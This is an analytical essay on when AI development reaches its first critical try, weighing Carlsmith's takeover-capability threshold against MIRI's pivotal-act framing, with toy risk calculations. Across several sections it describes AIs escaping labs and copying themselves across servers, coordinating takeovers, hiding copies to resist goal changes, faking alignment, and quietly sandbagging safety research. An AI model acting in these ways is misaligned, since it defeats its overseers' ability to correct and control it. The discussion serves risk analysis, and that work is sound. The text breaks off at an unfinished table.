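An AI that could take over the world is dangerous whether or not it could also save the world. Carlsmith therefore locates the first critical try without referring to pivotal acts, whereas MIRI's writers looked for the critical system among the AIs that could carry one out. The two approaches identify the same system only under special conditions.

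### Danger and deadline

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky defines the critical try by danger alone and gives five examples of AIs that are dangerous enough. Two are the nanotechnology builders, one with permission and one without. The third can break onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. The fourth can treat people as "manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to them, authorised or not. The fifth can improve itself until it has such abilities.

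Only the AI with permission to build nanotechnology looks like a system that someone has put to work on a pivotal act. Any of the others might be an ordinary product. For example, an AI that a company sells to answer questions about electricity bills would belong on the list if it were good enough at manipulating customers.

The pivotal act comes into Yudkowsky's argument because rivals impose a deadline. He treats the deadline and the single try as separate problems. He thinks having to align an AGI before a deadline would be a terrible threat to humanity by historical standards even if people could safely retry as often as they liked, and so would having a single try with unlimited time.

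A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay about the single try illustrated the difference with an asteroid on course for Earth. If people can send several missions to deflect it, they have a deadline but can learn from a mission that misses. If they instead build a shield close to Earth, they have a single try however early they finish it, because they cannot find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives.

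As Yudkowsky describes them, AI developers face both a deadline and the danger of building an AI that could kill everyone. A pivotal act would remove the deadline, but the AI that carries it out need not be the first one capable of killing everyone.

### What Carlsmith counts as critical

Carlsmith's 2024 essay places the critical try at the point where an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed if it tried to kill all humans and take over the world. Once an AI reaches that point, people's safety depends on its motives, because a takeover attempt would no longer fail. Carlsmith took this to be the standard version of the idea, and mostly had in mind Yudkowsky's definition of the critical try in terms of danger.

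Carlsmith also generalized the notion of a critical try. Any action that rests on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if a false assumption would lead to disaster. Suppose a company releases an AI because its tests indicate that the AI could not design a deadly virus even if it tried. The release is a critical try with respect to those tests, even if the company has no view about the AI's motives. Carlsmith expects many near-term AI safety arguments to be of this kind.

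A disaster that must never happen has to be avoided on every try, not only the first. A developer who survives running one AI that could take over may build a stronger one, and survival will then depend on the new AI's motives.

Carlsmith notes that the phrase "getting it right" can suggest that survival depends on the developers' skill. He imagines someone planning a small experiment near a supervolcano who thinks there is a 10% chance that the experiment will set off an eruption and kill everyone. Going ahead would be reckless, but it may be that no such experiment could set off that volcano, however badly it was done. Similarly, developers may not know whether an AI is only pretending to be aligned so that it can gain power later. If their training method happens never to produce AIs that do this, they will survive without having learned how to prevent it.

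Under the first-try argument, alignment must already work when the critical system runs, but it could work without anybody knowing why. Relying on this would be unwise, because developers could not tell whether their situation was fatal.

Carlsmith's marker is imprecise because whether an AI could take over is a matter of probability. There may be a series of AIs with steadily better chances and no definite first one that could succeed. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, pointed out that an AI with a 10% chance of success might still try if it expected stronger AIs to replace it.

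People might also not know that an AI had become able to take over, since this could happen without anyone planning it. MIRI's marker has a practical advantage here, because a developer who plans to use an AI for a pivotal act knows about the plan.

### One AI or many

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage by how many AIs are involved and how they act. He roughly counts copies of a model as one AI if they have a common origin and work toward the same outcomes in the world. He compares them to a person's clones, who would all want the same things done if the person were altruistic but would each look after themselves if the person were selfish. A million copies of one company's model could therefore count as one AI, while two similar models from different companies would count as two.

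| Type of advantage | When AIs have it | What disaster requires | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without other AIs' help | That AI tries | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together and are able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, but people could obstruct coordination and rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
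| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if several AIs sought it within a short period, even separately | All of them seek power within that period | Harder still, because stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if the AIs sought power over a long period | All of them seek power within that longer period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to notice and respond |

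Preventing a unilateral takeover by one AI can make a coordinated takeover by several more likely. People might need a superintelligent AI working on computer security to stop a superintelligent hacker, or a second AI to watch one whose behaviour they cannot understand. No single AI could then take over, but all of them together might be stronger than everyone else.

This doesn't mean they could do it, because they would have to coordinate, and people might deny them any private way to communicate. Simpler tools that people can check, or technologies that favour defenders, could also provide some of the protection. Carlsmith thinks such measures could help with AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but he is less hopeful about much more capable ones. He expects some group of AIs to gain this kind of advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

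AIs might also defeat people without working together. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country. A second AI later does the same in another country without knowing about the first. People may have dealt with the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may lose control of both AIs if the escapes are a few days apart.

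Many unconnected AIs are unlikely to all seek power at the same moment by coincidence, but a war could give all of them a better chance at once. One AI's open attempt could also prompt other AIs to try, because they want a share of what it wins or expect to be worse off if people defeat it.

The human case suggests that these advantages need not be alarming in themselves. No individual could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but some groups, such as armies, may already be able to take over a country. Carlsmith asks how much people feel safe from such groups because of their members' good values, and how much because of other things, such as the difficulty of organising a coup. If it is mostly the latter, AIs that coordinate easily could be much more dangerous than armies even if their values were no worse.

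### When the markers separate

The pivotal-act system is the point where failure first becomes fatal only if R and D are equal. If R is higher than D, some weaker system becomes critical first, and if R is lower, the pivotal-act system is not critical at all.

Suppose R is 70 and D is 50, and a developer builds systems at 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. Each has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned and killing everyone. The chance that everyone dies before the pivotal-act system runs is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Running that system raises the total to about 41%, so most of the risk would come from the four systems too weak to perform the pivotal act.

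MIRI's 2017 advice to build nothing stronger than necessary does not address the systems at capability levels 50 to 65. The developer would need to have solved alignment by level 50, or find a way to reach level 70 without running any system in between.

A sudden jump in capability could make the two markers coincide in practice. If training took a system straight from 49 to 70, the first AI that could kill everyone would also be the first that could end the danger. Yudkowsky expects sharp gains, which may be one reason he did not need to separate the markers. Christiano expects AIs to improve more gradually, in which case the systems between the two markers matter a great deal.

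If R is 40 and D is 60, the pivotal-act marker comes too early, because people could survive a failure at 40. In 2025 Carlsmith used the term "sweet spot" for a range like this, where AIs are strong enough to help a great deal with safety but too weak to take over. A successful rescue at 40 would also let people delay the first critical try for as long as they could stop others from building a system at 60.

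An AI may find it easier to destroy than to protect. In Yudkowsky's usual story of a takeover, an AI uses mail-order biology to get its first nanotechnology, which spreads through the air and kills everyone at the same moment. By contrast, machines that burned all the GPUs would have to leave people unharmed, and somebody would then have to stop anyone from replacing them.

Killing everyone would also stop every rival developer, so a forceful rescue resembles a takeover with the added requirement that people survive it. That requirement could make the rescue harder than a takeover, even with the developers' help. This supports the coupling for this kind of act and suggests that R is above D, which would put the first critical try before the pivotal-act system.

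Carlsmith's marker can also differ from D. An AI that could kill everyone might still depend on people to run the power stations and make its chips. It could then cause an unrecoverable catastrophe even though it could not take over the world. Such an AI would have a strong reason to wait, but it might not wait if it was reckless or did not care about its own survival.

An AI could also become critical even if its owners never meant to use it for a pivotal act. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AGI probably won't perform one. If progress is fairly slow, this AGI could not melt GPUs with nanotechnology. It would have to hack rival projects to sabotage them, then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. The people in charge might not dare to try. But an AI good enough at hacking could still be on Yudkowsky's list, because it could escape and build a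 more capable successor.

If the owners did try, the attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, even if the AI did exactly what they wanted. Under Carlsmith's general definition, the attempt would be a critical try with respect to the assumption that other countries would not retaliate, and solving alignment would not make that assumption true.

### A world already full of AIs

Christiano doubts that the first AI able to overpower humanity on its own would appear in a world like today's. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that Yudkowsky's stories describe what would happen if someone were magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. He thinks this scenario is very unlikely. He expects that before any AI can defeat everyone with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have radically advanced human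 research and development.

If weaker AIs kill everyone first, the critical try comes earlier than in Yudkowsky's stories and may involve many ordinary systems. If they advance research instead, the AI that builds nanotechnology will face defences that other AIs helped to design. It will then need more capability to take over than it would today, so D will be higher. The effect on R is less clear, because the same research could help inspectors find secret projects and help rivals hide them.

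Christiano also denies that being smart enough to improve itself is a crucial threshold for an AI. He expects AIs to improve themselves through the same kind of research that people do, and to get better at it gradually. Some examples in *AGI Ruin* depend on an AI improving itself or building something smarter. If that took months of experiments on large numbers of computers, people would have some chance to notice and interrupt it, so an AI's first run would not be critical merely because the AI could make some progress toward either.

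Christiano is still not confident that people would get much warning. He thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. He also thinks AIs may go from only doing research to controlling killer robots everywhere in less than a year. He and Yudkowsky disagree here mainly about whether one extraordinary AI appears in an otherwise familiar world.

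Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, and this one is a forecast. The small gaps between leading companies in 2026 give it some support, because they make it likely that several AIs of similar ability will exist at once. But he also thinks there is a real chance that AI will go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within months. If so, a three-month lead could cover much of the transition, and copies of one company's model might be far ahead of everything else during the period that mattered.

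People could also lose control before any AI or group of AIs was in a position to take it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought the most likely failure in the near term was that increasingly capable AIs would make meaningful human control a disadvantage. For example, a company whose managers check every decision might lose business to one that lets its AIs decide. If enough companies and governments let AIs decide, the AIs could gain a decisive advantage without having tried to. People might already be unable to change course by then, in which case the point of no return would come before Carlsmith's marker.

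### Before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Before, the AI cannot kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Their definition, which Adler quotes in a review of the book, uses neither "pivotal act" nor "decisive strategic advantage".

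This is very close to Carlsmith's marker. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also applies it to a set of superintelligences that could kill everyone if they preferred to. The supplement compares testing a weaker AI to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would make a good dictator of the country. People in the town can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. The real appointment is critical because of the power Bob would have, whether or not he could use it to save the country from anything.

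Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about having AIs keep each other in check. They think people would get only one try at such a scheme, because no one could fully test it until the AIs were jointly strong enough to kill everyone. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that having many AIs removes the critical try, but the number of AIs can still affect the odds of disaster. In Carlsmith's table, one AI's bad motives are enough for disaster if it has a unilateral advantage, while a coordinated takeover requires several AIs to have bad motives and act on them together.

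An alignment researcher in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejected the idea of a single decisive day. The researcher expected a long series of models with growing abilities and responsibilities, and thought people would see failures of increasing size along the way. But the researcher accepted that once AIs were deeply integrated into infrastructure, they could cause damage up to extinction if all of them suddenly turned malicious. So someone can doubt that there will be one critical system and still think AIs will collectively become able to kill everyone.

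The book's definition also includes the ability to resist changes to one's goals, which neither R nor D measures. An AI might be able to do this before it could kill anyone, for instance by hiding copies of itself on other people's computers. People would survive and could try to build a better AI, but they could not retrain the hidden copies. If those copies kept improving, they might eventually pass D with the goals they already had. For that AI, the last chance to correct its goals would have come well before D.

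### Why developers don't just stay below the danger threshold

If only D mattered, the obvious advice would be to stay below it. A developer whose system was at 49 could keep it there and sell it for useful work. Carlsmith's marker shows where the developer would start to depend on the AI's motives, but it gives no reason to go that far.

MIRI's pivotal-act definition contributes to the first-try argument mainly by explaining why even people who understand the danger might run a system that could kill them. If a reckless rival is about to reach 52 and R is 70, the careful developer cannot stop the rival with anything it can run safely. The developer then has a reason to build a system it would otherwise avoid, and to try to align it in time.

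That reason no longer applies if governments can keep everyone below D, as the book proposes. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, describes its remedy as a treaty to restrict superintelligence research, with controls on chips and algorithms like those Scher and colleagues worked out. The plan does not include having a careful company build the first superintelligence. In the supplement, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* rejects that idea because nobody can yet make an AI do what its operators intend, so their intentions make no difference.

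The aim of ending the acute risk period outlasted the idea of using an AI to do it. In explaining MIRI's change of strategy, the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says that a "megaproject" by humanity to end that period had come to seem more possible. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finds that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that one, people become able to restrict AI development and then probably halt it for a long time.

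Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one company cannot end the danger by stopping alone. According to Adler, they allow that AI executives could continue without contradicting themselves if they believed their project was the least bad of many. But they think such executives should say clearly that shutting down every project, including their own, would be better.

The treaty would delay the first critical try but not remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a halt as only a first step and do not claim that it could last indefinitely. They want superintelligence to be built eventually, once people know how to direct its goals. Whoever built it would still have to cross D for the first time, but if the treaty had held until then, they would not need the AI to save anyone from a rival.

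## The objection that no single act is needed

The first-try argument assumes that someone must end the acute risk period with a decisive act. People can agree that the period has to end but doubt that a single act has to end it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs could greatly reduce the danger even if no single action of theirs was pivotal.

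Aligned AIs could advance alignment research, so that developers make fewer mistakes with the next systems. They could convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI, which might change what companies and governments are willing to do. They could also consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. Suppose an AI escapes into a world with no others like it. It could earn a fortune by programming faster and more cheaply than anyone else, rent computers with the money, and break into machines with poor security. Now suppose millions of aligned AIs already do that programming. The pay is then low, and if those AIs have spent a year repairing software, few machines are easy to break into. The escaped AI is equally clever in both worlds, but in the second it grows more slowly and people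 have more time to find it.

Christiano thinks the search for single acts leads to unrealistic stories about the future and unrealistic ideas about what AI laboratories should do. Ngo makes a closely related complaint, that the idea seems to assume doom by default. Only something drastic can prevent destruction that is nearly certain, but many modest improvements might be enough if the danger in any one year is moderate and people can reduce it.

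### Adding up small reductions

To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody builds an AI that kills everyone. The chance of surviving ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and it keeps falling after that. A pivotal act that removes all the risk after two years raises the chance of survival to 0.8², or 64%.

Suppose that nobody carries out a pivotal act, but better research and security halve the risk every year, from 20% to 10%, then 5%, and so on. The chance of surviving indefinitely is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or about 65%. That is slightly better than with the pivotal act, and the acute risk period ends gradually, with no definite end date.

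| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving ten years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 11% | 0% |
| 20% for two years, then none after a pivotal act | 64% | 64% |
| 20%, then half the previous year's risk | 65% | 65% |
| 20%, 10%, then 5% every year | 48% | 0% |
| 20% divided by the number of the year | 54% | 0% |

The last two rows show how a gradual approach can fail. If the improvements stop once the risk is down to 5%, the chance of surviving fifty years is only about 6%. In the last row the risk keeps falling, but too slowly. It is 20% in the first year, 10% in the second and about 7% in the third, and the chance of survival is down to 34% after a century and still dropping. People have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. The halving risks add up to 40%, while the total in the last row grows without limit.

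So the premise is false as a general rule, because a series of small reductions can do as much as one act. But the series has to continue, which gives some support to Arbital's guarded definition, meant to stop people from passing off small contributions as decisive. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon worried that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them. He thought it plausible that ending the period does not take an all-or-nothing event, but he still wanted each plan to be at least part of a combination that could work.

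Halving the total risk every year is harder when the number of developers is growing. Suppose one developer poses a 20% risk in the first year. If the number of developers doubles every year while each one's risk halves, the total yearly risk hardly changes. Two developers at 10% give a total of 19%, and four at 5% give about 18.5%. The chance of surviving ten years is about 13%, even though each developer's risk keeps falling.

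The figure for the pivotal act is also too high, because it is correct only if the AI carrying out the act is aligned. If that AI has a 25% chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival drops from 64% to 48%. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard should therefore find the gradual route more attractive, if it exists.

### Pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs to make a large change of course, but he objects to getting the whole change from one person, institution or AI. He distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a safer state of the world, from the way people reach it.

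His example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AIs. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on everyone, but a pivotal process if various states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it.

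Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no pivotal weak act exists, so he more or less accepts the coupling for single acts. He treats it as a reason not to attempt them.

Critch also worries about how people would react. A laboratory that planned to burn all GPUs would frighten its rivals, who might rush to carry out pivotal acts of their own first. It would need employees who were willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company. A process causes less alarm because it can happen piece by piece. Critch argues that trying to get states and companies to coordinate is safer and more practical than planning a single act, though he does not predict that they will succeed.

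Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had used burning all GPUs as his example in order to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

Another commenter thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still depend on explosive warheads, so the system would in effect fire missiles at suspected AIs, sometimes by mistake and perhaps in China or Russia. Yet another argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would be hackable because it would have to be complicated and frequently updated. A superhuman AI could then stop it from raising the alarm until it was too late to use the emitters.

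These are serious problems for the immune system, but they matter less for the distinction between acts and processes. Governments could agree to inspect and shut down their own data centres, and that process would need no missiles. But dividing up the work does not make every part easy. If the detection software has to outwit a superhuman hacker, writing it may require an AI above D, and that AI's first run would be critical even though it was doing only one job among many.

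One alignment researcher who shares some of Christiano's dislike of pivotal acts prefers to talk about an "AI defence system" against unaligned AI. This term leaves open what the system would look like and who would run it. It still implies that people need an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in such a system, so the researcher keeps more of MIRI's argument than Christiano does.

*Success without dignity* uses the term "deployment problem" for the risk that someone will deploy an irrecoverably dangerous AI after others have learned to make powerful AIs safe. It says that aligning roughly human-level AIs could plausibly be cheap and easy. Aligned AIs might then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, which would put people in a good position to stop the rest. It says that aligning them could also plausibly be extremely hard, in which case developers could not count on this numerical advantage.

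### What happens to the required capability

R, the lowest capability sufficient to end the acute risk period, is easy to define for a single act, because a system either can or cannot carry it out, but harder to define for a process. On the invented scale, an AI at 30 might repair software, one at 45 might help with alignment research, and one at 55 might help inspectors find hidden data centres. The AI at 55 might be unnecessary if governments supplied more inspectors, and even an AI at 60 might be too weak if they supplied none. Many combinations of AIs and human effort would be sufficient, so R has no single value.

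Someone could instead define R as the level of the most capable AI that the process uses at any stage, which would be 55 in the example. The coupling seems to hold if D is still 50 when that AI is used, but by then the AI at 30 has been repairing software for years, and its work may have raised D to 60. In that case people could survive a failure of the AI at 55, and no single AI in the process would ever have been able to kill everyone.

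A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 post about whether AI will progress smoothly or in jumps, noted that no single AI can kill everyone now and suggested trying to keep it that way as AIs improve.

Another participant doubted that the defences would be ready in time. People and their AIs would have to prepare for hostile nanomachines, engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid, ecological collapse, information warfare, the theft of military hardware and attempts to trick countries into nuclear war before an out-of-control AI could create any of these threats. Some of the defences may be harder to build than the attacks. The defenders would also have to obey laws that the hostile AI could ignore, and they might not trust their own AIs enough to use them fully. For example, defending nuclear weapons against a superhuman hacker might require giving an AI full access to the computers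 that control them, which no military is likely to do.

The participant thought that people could probably survive one missing defence, unless it was the one against nanomachines, but that there were many ways for two or three to be missing. If each of the seven defences independently had a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that at least two would be missing is about 15%, which is much better than certain catastrophe but still a large risk to take even once.

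This is also a problem for Christiano's idea of using up free energy. Companies will use AIs to do profitable work, so competition may well use up the easy ways to make money. Nobody makes much money from guarding against a plague that has not happened, so somebody has to decide to pay for that defence.

### Layers of safety

A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* called the pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy but harder one. Nobody can state exactly what it would take to reduce the risk from AI, whereas "build nanomachines that destroy GPUs" is a clear task. The commenter suspected that people choose the clear task because it is clear, even though they are less likely to succeed at it.

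The commenter instead compared making AI safe to making a nuclear power station safe. Engineers add many layers of protection and stop each failure from spreading. Heroic action sometimes helps too. An armed team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down safely would have prevented the disaster. But most of a power station's safety comes from its ordinary protections, and the commenter expected the same of AI.

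A defender of pivotal acts replied that AGI is new and that other complex systems are a poor guide to it. The defender added that even if heroic action rarely matters, knowing this doesn't help anyone recognize an exception. The defender did not believe that a smooth process could lead from the world of 2022 to a good future without any major deliberate step, and thought vague plans feel more hopeful largely because nobody has had to work out their drawbacks.

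The commenter thought smooth routes did exist, and that "steering forces" such as profit and culture could push developers along them. For example, companies may work harder on alignment because aligned AIs perform better. The commenter did not claim that this pressure would be enough, and it probably would not be, since customers can reward only the good behaviour they see.

The power station analogy supports the gradual view only if failures stay small enough for the next layer to catch, but an AI above D might defeat several layers at once.

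### The example of nuclear weapons

People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without anyone removing the danger through a decisive act. In a second conversation, published in 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether the same could happen with AI. Ngo imagined a Yudkowsky in the 1930s predicting that, thirty years after the first nuclear bomb, people would be able to build one in their back yards and governments would be too incompetent to stop them. Ngo thought this Yudkowsky would have called an accurate account of the next eighty years "insanely optimistic".

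Yudkowsky said "maybe", and agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. He attributed this to features that AI lacks. Nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war, many countries cannot mine uranium, and enrichment centrifuges have remained difficult to build. AI, by contrast, becomes more profitable as it becomes more powerful, up to some unknown level at which it kills everyone. He compared this to a bomb that produces a stream of gold but ignites the atmosphere if its owner turns the stream up too far.

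AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that its software keeps improving. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that AI algorithms became 44 times more efficient over seven years. Yudkowsky thought governments could control AI through another seven years like that if it were otherwise like nuclear weapons, with danger levels that everyone knew and no one was tempted to exceed. But a fundamentally new method might then force them to control individual GPUs.

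Arms control has worked better when countries could check on each other. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the conversation, said that the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons included working verification. The treaty on biological weapons had none, because the major powers did not care much about those weapons, and Shulman considered it a failure. He thought the AI equivalent of that treaty would be a pleasant statement of safety principles that countries signed and then ignored. A gradual process can therefore produce more than empty promises, but only if somebody enforces it.

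Nuclear history also supports Christiano less than it may seem to, because the danger has continued. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe were 0.5% a year, people would have about a 67% chance of getting through eighty years, and those who did could easily think the problem was solved. Ending a danger gradually requires people to keep reducing it, because holding it at a low level only postpones the disaster.

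### How quickly AI improves

Soares saw two large disagreements in the second conversation. One was whether AIs quickly become frightening once they have a deep general ability to solve problems. The other was how easily people could end the acute risk period, for example through politics alone or with AIs that were not frightening. The two are connected because a gradual process needs time to work.

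The example with a 20% risk every year spreads the danger evenly. Under Yudkowsky's time limit of at most two years, most of the danger would come at the end. Suppose the risk is 5% in each of the first two years and 95% in the third. A pivotal act at the end of the second year would give people a 90% chance of surviving all three years. Halving the third year's risk instead would give them only about a 47% chance. If the danger arrives this suddenly, Yudkowsky is right that people need something drastic.

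Christiano expects the danger from AI and the means of reducing it to grow together. He thinks AIs could easily go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it over a few years, and that each generation of AIs in that time could help people prepare for the next. He considers Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp jumps unjustified, and thinks it rests partly on a poor analogy with the evolution of primates.

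*Continuity Assumptions* explains that if AIs improve gradually, developers should at some point have an AI that tries to deceive them but is bad at it. They can test for deception throughout training, and slow down or stop when the AI starts to get better at it. If deception appears in one jump, the first AI that tries it may already be good enough to succeed.

A critic in the discussion pointed out that progress can be smooth and still too fast for the smoothness to help. An AI that went from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours would pass through every level in between, but its developers might be asleep for a third of that time. The critic expected the change to take perhaps a year or two, and thought people would waste most of that time because the safety problems would be hard and competition would prevent a pause. The critic considered a change spread over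 thirty years to be a different case. The post's defender replied that developers could still choose to stop partway, especially if an earlier, smaller disaster had made them watchful.

The premise therefore depends on how fast AIs improve compared with how fast people can respond. Christiano never ruled out a fast change, and in November 2026 he warned that AIs could take over within six to twelve months. In that time, a process that halves the risk once a year would halve it at most once.

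## The objection that AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

The most direct objection to the coupling is that AIs will be strong enough to end the danger before any is strong enough to kill everyone, so R is below D. Critics who say this usually expect AIs to become good at alignment research while still too weak to take over.

At the start of his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo agreed that people would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs, but thought they might never face that problem in full, because at some point AIs would be doing most of the work. Yudkowsky objected that alignment research requires more dangerous thinking than engineering nanotechnology does.

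According to Yudkowsky, the danger comes from what else an AI can easily find once it understands a subject. For example, an AI that has studied how people supervise AIs also knows where the supervision is weak. When he and Ngo discussed what a safer system would look like, Yudkowsky expected the first workable method, if anyone found one, to be 98% keeping the AI away from dangerous topics and 2% letting it think about one such topic without coming up with a strategy that kills people. An AI doing alignment research would have to work on those dangerous topics all the time.

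He conceded that an AGI about as bright as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and that people could get some use out of it. An AGI at Einstein's level worried him more. Ngo's proposal probably needs an AGI closer to Einstein's level, because many clever people have already failed to solve alignment.

Alignment research doesn't stop rivals by itself, either. Suppose an AI at 40 discovers how to align any system, but ending the acute risk period still takes a system at 70. R is still 70, and if D is 60, the coupling still holds. The developers would have a much better chance of surviving the first critical try, because the AI would have done much of their preparation. For R to fall to 40, AIs at that level would also have to help hold everyone else back, perhaps by finding hidden data centres or producing evidence that persuades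 governments to act.

### Useful in small ways first

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AIs will become before they are catastrophically dangerous. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he describes research as a cycle of generating ideas, recognising problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks AIs should be able to do a little of each long before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to be able to greatly accelerate alignment research too.

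Christiano is answering the argument that an AI able to improve itself will quickly reach a lethal level of capability while people's understanding of alignment stands still. If the same AIs speed up research on both capabilities and alignment, people will reach the lethal level sooner but will also learn how to handle it sooner. Christiano says Yudkowsky seems to expect explosive self-improvement before AIs make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment, and he considers this expectation mostly unjustified.

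Christiano admits that this does not solve the problem. If people can't solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AIs would. Carlsmith answers this in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He borrows the term "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product") from the alignment researcher Jan Leike to describe AIs that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building these is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researchers first and finish faster with their help. People may also be able to build the AI researchers but not an aligned superintelligence directly, in which case only the indirect route works.

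This argument doesn't help if both are beyond people's abilities. It also leaves open whether the AI researchers would be below D. Carlsmith expects any AI that could cause a loss of control to be capable of expert alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. On this view, the research requires no more capability than causing a loss of control does, which is what Ngo needs. But the gap could be tiny, and an AI capable of good research may not do it for the people who ask.

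People would therefore have to check the AIs' work. Yudkowsky argues that they couldn't check an AI's proposed pivotal act, and Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that verifying a solution is much easier than coming up with one in almost every field of research and development. For example, someone who couldn't design a better battery can still measure how long one lasts.

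How far this applies to alignment depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes tasks where success is a number that goes up, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Much alignment research is ordinary science. If an AI proposes a new way to detect lies, for instance, researchers can try it on a model they have trained to lie. But if nobody can safely run the system at 70, whether a method that works at 45 will still work at 70 is partly a conceptual question. Human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, so their judgement may not be a reliable test of an AI's arguments.

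People also judge work partly by its source. A researcher usually has good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to solve the problem, but may have much less reason to think so of an AI. Carlsmith hopes to automate empirical research first, since people can check it fairly well, and then use a great deal of it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. Christiano's general rule is enough for the first step, but the second depends on how much of the conceptual work people can turn into experiments.

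### The sweet spot

In Carlsmith's "sweet spot", AIs can help a great deal with safety but cannot take over. Its upper end depends on the precautions people have taken. Developers can extend it by monitoring and restricting AIs they do not trust. The rest of the world can extend it with more secure computers and better surveillance for new diseases, and AIs could help build both.

The lower end varies too, because different jobs may need different levels of ability. An AI at 35 might be good enough to help governments negotiate an agreement, while useful alignment research might need one at 45. If D is 42, people could use AIs safely for the negotiations but not for the research.

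Carlsmith is not confident that people will benefit from a sweet spot. There might not be one, if the first AIs that can transform safety work can also take over. Progress might be so fast that developers pass through it before they get much safety work done. Or people might have AIs that are capable of the work but fail to get it out of them. An AI trained on reviewers' approval could learn to write papers that reviewers like, whether or not the papers are correct. A scheming AI could secretly do worse work on safety than on making models more capable.

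Pausing when AIs are useful for safety research but can't yet take over is more dangerous than pausing earlier, because the AIs are closer to being able to take over and are good enough at research to advance capabilities quickly if anyone lets them. But a year's pause is more valuable when AIs can spend it on safety research, which is a reason to wait if people will tolerate only one pause. An early pause might also make a later one easier, since governments would have had some practice. And a company that plans to race until the last safe moment and then pause is asking others to trust it a lot.

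The sweet spot can give developers who continue past D more time and help to get the AIs' motives right, but it makes the first critical try unnecessary only if people stop there.

### How long the window lasts

If R is below D, the time available is the distance between them divided by the speed at which AIs cross it:

window in years = (D − R) ÷ yearly growth in capability

With R at 40, D at 60 and growth of 10 points a year, the window lasts two years. If growth is 20 points a year, it lasts one. The formula assumes that D stays fixed and growth is steady. If AIs start to speed up research when they reach 50, and growth doubles from 10 points a year to 20 at that point, the window lasts a year and a half.

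Better defences can raise D in the meantime. If capability rises by 10 points a year and D rises by 5, the AIs take four years to close the 20-point gap instead of two. If D also rises by 10, they never close it. Slowing capability growth from 10 points a year to 5 would also turn two years into four, even without new defences. This is the appeal of the pacing proposals that companies made in 2026.

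The length of the window matters less than what people get done in it. Suppose one year's work means the amount of alignment research that would have taken a year at the pace before AIs began to help.

| Yearly growth in capability | Speed of alignment research | Length of window | Alignment work done in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
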